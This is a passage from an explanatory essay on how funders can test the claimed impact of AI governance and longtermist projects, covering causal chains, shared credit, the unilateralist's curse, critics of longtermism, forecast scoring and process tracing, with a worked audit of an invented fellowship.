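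Nanotechnology is the most useful of the four cases for judging the indirect pathway, because the field had an opportunity and missed it. Muehlhauser thought that its early advocates, like those of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), had sought public attention before doing much technical work. Established scientists resented the publicity and wanted to keep their distance. By 2000 Drexler's supporters had a following and an organisation but little credibility with the people who would decide how to spend the money.

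Even this failure was famous enough for someone to write about it, and nobody has probably written about many of the fields that never got a chance to have influence. For a less biased sample, researchers could list every field that a large foundation tried to build in one decade, such as the 1970s, and trace what happened to each.

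## How do stories for impact mislead, and how can they be checked?

The person who writes a story for impact chooses its steps, the future it assumes and the measure of success, often after deciding to do the project. This freedom leads to several common mistakes. A funder can catch many of them by asking for probabilities and dates in advance.

### Long chains

A plan can be unlikely to work even if every step in it is likely. Suppose a think tank publishes a memo proposing that AI developers report dangerous accidents. For the memo to prevent a catastrophe, a legislator has to take up the proposal, the legislature has to pass it, an agency has to write a workable rule, and companies have to comply. Officials then have to notice a warning in the reports and act on it in time. If each of the six steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is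 only about 12%.

Extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The memo might help in several ways. If three independent routes each have a 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 31%. But if the routes share their first four steps, up to companies complying with the rule, that chance falls to about 21%, for the same reason as in Wiblin's lobbying example.

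Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a good plan look hopeless, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who make this mistake forget that each success is a reason to expect the next. A proposal that has passed a divided legislature must have broad support, so companies may be more willing to comply with it. If the chance of success in the example rises by five points at each step, from 70% at the first to 95% at the last, a single route has a 31% chance of succeeding.

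A funder can ask an applicant to estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, multiply those chances, and compare the result with how often similar campaigns succeed. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that policy changed on about 40% of the issues they followed, so an applicant who claims an 80% chance of a new law should have an unusually good reason.

### Failure that counts as success

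Suppose a group campaigns for a law that would license AI developers. The group reports that it achieved its intended policy effect if the law passes, and that it built relationships and expertise if the law fails. Because it would claim success either way, its report can't help a funder decide whether the campaign was a good idea.

The claim about relationships may still be true. A year after California's governor vetoed an AI bill, the state enacted a weaker law. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), by the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt, gives the older example of the Equal Rights Amendment. The campaign to add it to the US Constitution failed, but its supporters achieved many of their larger aims through the courts.

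*Meta-EA Needs Models*, a blog post about recruiting people to effective altruism, suggests checking whether work is on the right scale to achieve its claimed benefit. Recruiters who can't show that they produce committed members may point to other benefits, such as spreading ideas to future politicians. The post argues that those aims would call for work on a very different scale. For example, an organisation that wanted most machine-learning engineers to be mildly worried about AI would not spend its time getting to know thirty students.

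A funder can test the licensing campaign in the same way. If two experienced lobbyists went to every meeting with legislators while the junior staff stayed in the office, training advocates is unlikely to have been a large benefit of the campaign, even though this was a sensible way to pass a law.

The group should write down its indirect story before the campaign starts and say what would count as evidence for it. It might predict that three junior employees will be able to run meetings alone by the end of the campaign, or that legislators' offices will still call for advice after the vote. The campaign could then fail on both stories, which makes success on either one more informative.

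### The project that wins on every measure

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) begins with a man who thinks donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that it is best for that too. Lewis thinks she should suspect that he started with the opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

Even when two qualities tend to go together, the same option is rarely best on both. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance also plays a part, because only one option can be best on the first measure, and one of the many that are nearly as good will probably do better on the second. If a funder compares fifty projects whose effects on policy and on training are unrelated, the chance that the same project is best at both is 2%.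 A positive relationship raises that chance, but Lewis expects it to remain low in most cases.

A think tank that has always written long reports might argue that a long report is the best way to influence a bill, train junior staff and attract newcomers. But legislators might prefer two pages, staff might learn more from ten short assignments, and newcomers might prefer a course.

Lewis accepts that one option is more likely to be best on both measures when there are few options or the measures are closely related. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* goes further, arguing that it would not be surprising if the same projects were best for the far future and for people alive today, though it doesn't claim that they are. A critic of this kind of argument gave the example of removing sulphur from diesel, which is an excellent way to clean the air but does little for the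 climate, although many other policies help with both.

A more modest claim is much less suspicious. For example, an applicant could say that a report is the best way to influence the bill and a fairly good way to train staff. The funder can then ask which project the applicant would choose if only training mattered. If the answer is again a long report, the funder has reason to ask what else the applicant considered.

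Lewis also suggests watching for people who change their minds about what matters but not about what to do. A researcher who used to worry about biased hiring software and now worries about human extinction should be suspicious if writing the same paper still seems like the best use of their year. But he points out that a biased person can be right, so suspicion is only a reason to look harder at the argument.

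### Capacity that only builds capacity

Peter Hurford used the term "meta trap" for a movement that becomes very good at growing without helping anyone. He described paying someone to find mentors for new student groups, whose members would later donate to charity. He had funded a version of this plan himself, but he worried that such groups might start telling students that the best thing they could do was to set up more groups. He compared this to an imaginary "Club Club" that exists only to recruit its own members.

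If most graduates of an AI governance course went on to teach or advertise it, each year's report could show more students and teachers even though no government office had gained an adviser. Sempere's model also contains this trap.

A critic replied that nobody wants a movement to spend everything on growth, so what matters is how much it already spends. He guessed that effective altruism spent less than 5% of its resources on indirect work, including research into priorities. Hurford divided his own donations equally between direct and indirect work, so by his standard the movement needed more indirect work. The critic's guess is about ten years old and compared indirect work with a large amount of spending on global health, so a funder can't use it to judge whether AI governance has the right balance today.

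Some of Ord's readers thought that direct work attracts recruits, and the charity evaluator GiveWell's experience supports this view. GiveWell attributed much of its most valuable publicity to enthusiastic people who had sought it out, and thought the quality of its research had mattered most to its growth.

A training programme can guard against the trap by counting alumni who work on AI policy separately from those who recruit and train others. If 15 out of 20 alumni advise officials or draft rules, the programme is producing people the field can use. If 15 run training programmes instead, the funder needs to know what their trainees are doing, and should set a date by which enough of those trainees must be doing direct work.

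### Counting the same benefit several times

Suppose a think tank drafts an AI bill and an advocacy group finds sponsors for it. The bill would have failed if either group had not been involved. Each group spends $600,000, and their funders think the law is worth $1 million. Each can truthfully claim that its $600,000 made a $1 million difference, but together they spent $1.2 million on a law worth $1 million.

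Two groups can each count the full benefit of the same outcome as their counterfactual impact without making an arithmetical mistake. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit of *x*. Each has a counterfactual impact of *x*, and so do all four together. The individual figures add up to more than the joint impact because each one assumes that the other three still do their part.

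The right figure therefore depends on the decision. If the think tank has already drafted the bill, a funder can spend $600,000 on advocacy and get a $1 million benefit. A funder deciding whether to pay for both groups should compare the total of $1.2 million with that same $1 million benefit.

Some people prefer to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here it credits each group with $500,000, which correctly implies that neither should spend $600,000 if both are still deciding. But the funder who can complete a nearly finished project would be wrong to rely on it.

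Groups can also contribute to a law without any one of them being necessary. If five groups campaign and any three would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the law would have failed if none of them had campaigned.

One charity evaluator used to ask advocacy groups how much of the credit for a policy they deserved, but it couldn't interpret answers like "40%". It found it more useful to ask when the policy would have changed without them. An answer such as "two years later" is still a guess, but officials and rival groups can say why they disagree with it. Funders of training programmes can also compare the names that programmes list as successes, since a course, a fellowship and a career adviser might each report the same person.

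### Harms that nobody wrote down

Clarke warned that a harmful policy could constrain later policy. Teles and Schmitt describe how even a small success can do this. Politicians who pass a modest law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners may be too exhausted to ask for more. An early victory can also alert opponents who had not been paying attention. Suppose a legislature requires AI audits but lets companies choose what the auditors see. Advocates of stricter audits would then have to explain why the existing law isn't enough.

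#### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project becomes more likely when many people can start it independently. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

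Suppose ten groups are considering a campaign that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 65%. If they acted only when most of them agreed, the chance would be far below 1%.

But giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken group can then stop a good campaign. The three authors discuss sharing information and voting as ways to avoid both errors. Before launching a campaign, a group can ask others who could have launched it why they didn't. They may know about a danger or have been busy.

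#### Cluelessness

Some effects are hard to include in any estimate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two cases in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. In the first, helping someone across the road could by chance change who is born centuries later, but there is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out. In the second, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

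AI governance often looks like the complex case. Muehlhauser's doubt about tighter regulation is an example, since there are serious arguments both that regulation would reduce the risk and that it would increase the risk.

Leaving AI unregulated also has large effects that nobody can predict well, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem. A funder can still prefer projects whose early effects are visible and whose mistakes people can correct. Applicants usually mention a few risks, but a funder can also pay someone who opposes the project to write the story of how it does harm, since an opponent has a reason to look for the worst risk.

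### Stories that need one particular future

A rule that covers only the largest training runs is based on the assumption that dangerous AI will need a great deal of computing power. If developers find a way to reach the same abilities with much less, the rule will not cover the systems it was meant to cover. Its supporters may describe accurately how it would work if the assumption holds, but never mention what would happen if it doesn't.

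A project that helps in only one future can be the best choice. Suppose it is worth 100 units in a future that has a 15% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 15, so it is better than a project worth 12 units in every future. But if it also does 5 units of harm in the other 85% of cases, its expected value falls to 10.75, and the second project is better.

Applicants should therefore say what their project would do in several futures, including ones where AI arrives much earlier or later than they expect. A sentence on each is often enough to show whether the project would be useless or harmful if their expectations are wrong.

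### Who gains from a good story

Dafoe observed that grant applications reward researchers for concrete stories, and advocates have a similar incentive after the work is done. Teles and Schmitt write that many groups will each claim to have been decisive in passing the same law, although no successful campaign is the work of a single organisation.

A vague application would be worse than a specific one. If an applicant predicts that a particular committee will adopt a particular clause next year, the prediction could turn out to be wrong, and a funder can learn from that. But applicants who describe success concretely still tend to be vague about what failure would look like.

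Asking staff to be honest may not be enough. Jeremy Smith's book *Epic Measures* describes how, in the 1990s, different groups at the World Health Organization estimated deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the figures for the four biggest killers in one poor country and got a total higher than the number of deaths there from all causes. His colleagues largely dismissed the problem, which would have embarrassed their superiors. A separate project solved it by estimating all the causes of death together.

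A foundation could similarly pay an outside evaluator to assess its grants. It also has to accept that many grants will fail, because if it renews grants only when recipients report success, most recipients will find some success to report.

### Critics from outside the field

Critics outside longtermism think these mistakes begin earlier, with the choice of problem. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to multiplying a subjective probability by an enormous number of future lives. Even a 1% chance of affecting all future generations then outweighs any harm to people alive now. They argue that the precise-looking result hides how little anyone knows, and that rights and dignity get less weight because they are hard to quantify.

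CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, makes a related objection. Policymakers normally discount future effects, partly because those effects may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero and focus on one disaster. As a result, according to CEPS, they overlook goals other than survival, such as education, as well as climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

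Longtermists can answer part of this. They usually reject discounting a person's welfare just because the person will live later, but they can still discount for the chance that a benefit never arrives. Their case also doesn't have to depend on tiny probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years. Anyone who accepts a risk that large has a strong reason to act for the sake of people already alive.

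Ord's estimate is a personal judgement, as the critics say. But a government that ignores a risk is also judging how likely it is, and a stated number is easier to challenge. The objection about rights is harder to answer with a better number. If a proposal would reduce extinction risk by letting the police read everyone's messages, someone who thinks privacy is a right may reject it whatever the calculation shows.

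#### Which harms get a story

Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes, though they say this claim of bias needs more empirical research. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. A funder should test both stories the same way, by estimating the probability of each step. Loi and colleagues don't give any probabilities for theirs, but they are right that a story isn't less important just because it is harder to model.

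They also treat access as proof of influence, a mistake they might criticise in a grant report. Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. They say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he would have been a natural choice to help lead that work even without the fellow. It would take more evidence to show that the fellow changed anything.

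#### Do stories about risk narrow the options?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could cause human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities. The study found that each text presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its camp's solution. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that solution is an international "off switch" for AI development.

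If officials accept such a story, they may ignore ordinary measures such as compensation for people harmed by AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer a pragmatic approach in which governments record actual incidents, test policies on a small scale and revise them. They see the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order as an example of the thinking they criticise, because it treats larger models as more dangerous and omits much about how people use them.

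Their study doesn't show that the stories caused any of these policies. They acknowledge it's unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. One text also can't represent everyone who worries about existential risk. Dafoe, for instance, wanted work on several very different futures. Many of the policies longtermists support, such as incident reporting, would also fit the pragmatic approach well.

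The main longtermist reply is that governments can't learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that pragmatic governments can still plan for such scenarios, as long as they treat the scenarios as hypotheses. They point to nuclear regulators, who combined risk models with lessons from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They concede that the comparison may fail if the first catastrophic AI accident leaves nobody able to learn from it.

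The disagreement is therefore about whether smaller accidents will give enough warning. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the pragmatic view, because it was a serious failure that people could study and respond to. But it doesn't show that every dangerous system will fail in a small way first.

### How evaluators check a story

Suppose a foundation has to decide in late 2026 whether to fund a new fellowship that would place 25 people a year in government offices and have each of them publish a policy memo. One of the first memos would propose that AI developers report near misses, meaning accidents that almost caused serious harm. The foundation could check this project in several ways, some before it pays and others years later.

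#### Recording forecasts and scoring them

Before making a grant, staff can write down specific predictions with probabilities, and someone can later record which came true. Open Philanthropy does this for many of its grants. In *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), it reported on more than 700 scored forecasts.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For each forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was about 0.22, only a little better than that, although a forecaster who takes on very uncertain questions can't expect a score near zero.

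The people who made Open Philanthropy's forecasts usually scored them too, and the scored forecasts weren't a random sample. A bigger limitation is that staff can score only outcomes they can observe. They can find out whether a fellow got a job by 2029, but they will probably never find out whether the fellow reduced the risk of extinction.

#### Contribution analysis

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that are only one of several possible causes of a result. His 2008 guide, *Contribution analysis*, has six steps. The evaluator states the causal question, writes a theory of change with its assumptions and risks, and gathers the existing evidence. The evaluator then writes a "contribution story" and looks for its weak points, collects more evidence on them, and revises the story.

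Suppose a bill in 2029 requires developers to report near misses. To claim that the fellowship contributed, an evaluator would have to show that the memo came out, that officials read it, and that they used it when drafting the bill. The evaluator would also have to consider other explanations, such as a recent accident or a similar rule in another country. They might conclude that the accident prompted the government to act and that the memo led it to cover near misses as well as actual harm.

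This method suits policy work because it doesn't require a control group. But it can't measure precisely how large a contribution was, and a sympathetic evaluator can write a convincing story from weak evidence. Someone with a rival explanation should therefore review the draft.

#### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to test such explanations against detailed evidence from a single case. They ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

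Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If the near-miss clause was already in a draft written before the memo, the memo can't have inspired it. Researchers call this check a hoop test. A memo that came before the clause passes the test, but that proves little about whether it inspired the clause, since officials receive many memos that they never use.

Other evidence can strongly support an explanation, although its absence wouldn't disprove it. This is a smoking-gun test. Suppose the bill repeats an unusual definition of a near miss that appears in the memo and nowhere else. Before seeing this, the evaluator thought there was a 20% chance that the memo had caused the clause. The definition would appear in the bill 60% of the time if the memo had caused the clause and 3% of the time if it hadn't. The new probability is:

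(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 83%

A friendly remark from an official about the fellowship would change the estimate much less, because officials are often polite about memos they ignored.

Even with perfect evidence about the clause, the evaluator would still have to ask whether another group would have proposed something similar a month later, and whether the clause is good.

#### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

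Teles and Schmitt doubt that funders can evaluate a single campaign reliably. They compare American health care reform, which passed in 2010, with the campaign to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits. Both had years of preparation, ample money and support from large businesses, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly luck.

They see evaluation as a craft that depends on knowing the politics and the people. Interim goals can mislead, because policy on an issue may stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. They advise funders to judge whole portfolios over the longest feasible period, and to consider whether policies last and whether an organisation adapts well when circumstances change. Evaluators should also consider how an organisation helps others, since a group that trains young advocates and loses them to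 better-known organisations may be more valuable than its own record suggests.

The drawback of this advice is that if a long period without results is normal, an ineffective group can ask for patience indefinitely. Looking at a portfolio of grants partly solves this problem. Suppose a foundation makes 15 independent grants and gives each a 20% chance of changing a policy within three years. One failure is unsurprising, but the chance that all 15 fail is only about 3.5%, so 15 failures would be good evidence that the foundation was too optimistic.

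Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes rating campaigns on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions, to help structure experts' judgement when they compare possible grants. The foundation could combine such ratings with dated forecasts for the invented fellowship. Fellows should be free to drop a memo topic when the politics change, as long as the original forecast stays on the record.

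### An audit of the invented fellowship

The foundation writes the following table before it pays for the first two years. All the probabilities are invented.

| | Direct story | Indirect story |
|---|---|---|
| **What should happen** | Officials adopt a proposal because of a memo, and the resulting rule helps them to stop a dangerous AI project. | The fellowship leads more capable people to work on AI policy, and they improve later decisions, whatever becomes of the memos. |
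| **Probability** | 20% that a memo causes a change in an official draft, 6% that the change also becomes law, and about 1% that the law prevents a serious accident by 2035. | 60% that the fellowship passes the jobs test below, and 25% that it also clearly improves an important decision by 2032. |
| **Dated indicator** | By 31 December 2029, a published bill or draft rule contains a proposal from a memo, and process tracing supports the link. | By 31 December 2029, at least five more of the 50 fellows than of 50 narrowly rejected applicants have long-term jobs in AI policy. |
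| **Result that would refute it** | No draft contains such a proposal by that date, or records show that officials already had the idea. | The fellows are no more likely than the rejected applicants to have such jobs. |
| **Possible harm** | Few companies report near misses, officials take this as proof that AI is safe, and legislators see no need for a stronger law. | Fellows give confident but bad advice, or the press treats them as a donor's agents and offices stop trusting outside experts. |

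The small probabilities in the direct column come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The foundation thinks a change in a draft has a 30% chance of becoming law, which brings the cumulative probability to 6%. It thinks such a law has a 15% chance of preventing a serious accident by 2035, which brings the cumulative probability to about 1%. That 1% chance could still be worth paying for if the accident would be bad enough.

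If no memo has influenced a draft by the end of 2029, the direct story has failed for these two groups of fellows. This doesn't make the grant a bad decision, since the foundation gave that result an 80% chance. The foundation should consider the failure alongside results from its other grants before deciding whether its forecasts were too high.

The comparison with rejected applicants needs both years of fellows. If the fellowship raises the chance of a policy job from 45% to 60% and each group has 25 people, the fellows would still do no better than the rejected applicants about 18% of the time by chance. With 50 in each group, this falls to about 8%. The evaluator also has to search equally hard for both groups, because rejected applicants who left the field are less likely to answer a survey.

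In the indirect story, fellows get jobs and then improve decisions. To test the second step, the foundation could choose 15 fellows at random and ask an outside evaluator to look for decisions those fellows changed on subjects other than their memos. A panel whose members disagree about AI risk could then judge whether each change was an improvement. If the evaluator finds no changes, or the panel thinks most were mistakes, the foundation shouldn't count the fellows' jobs as a success.

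The two stories have separate tests, so different results lead to different decisions. If the fellows do well but the memos have no influence, the foundation could keep the fellowship and drop the memos, unless employers say the memos helped fellows get hired. If the memos influence drafts but the fellows do no better than the rejected applicants, paying experienced writers for memos would probably be cheaper. If both stories fail, the foundation has a strong reason to end the fellowship, and its organizers can't defend it with a benefit they thought of afterwards.
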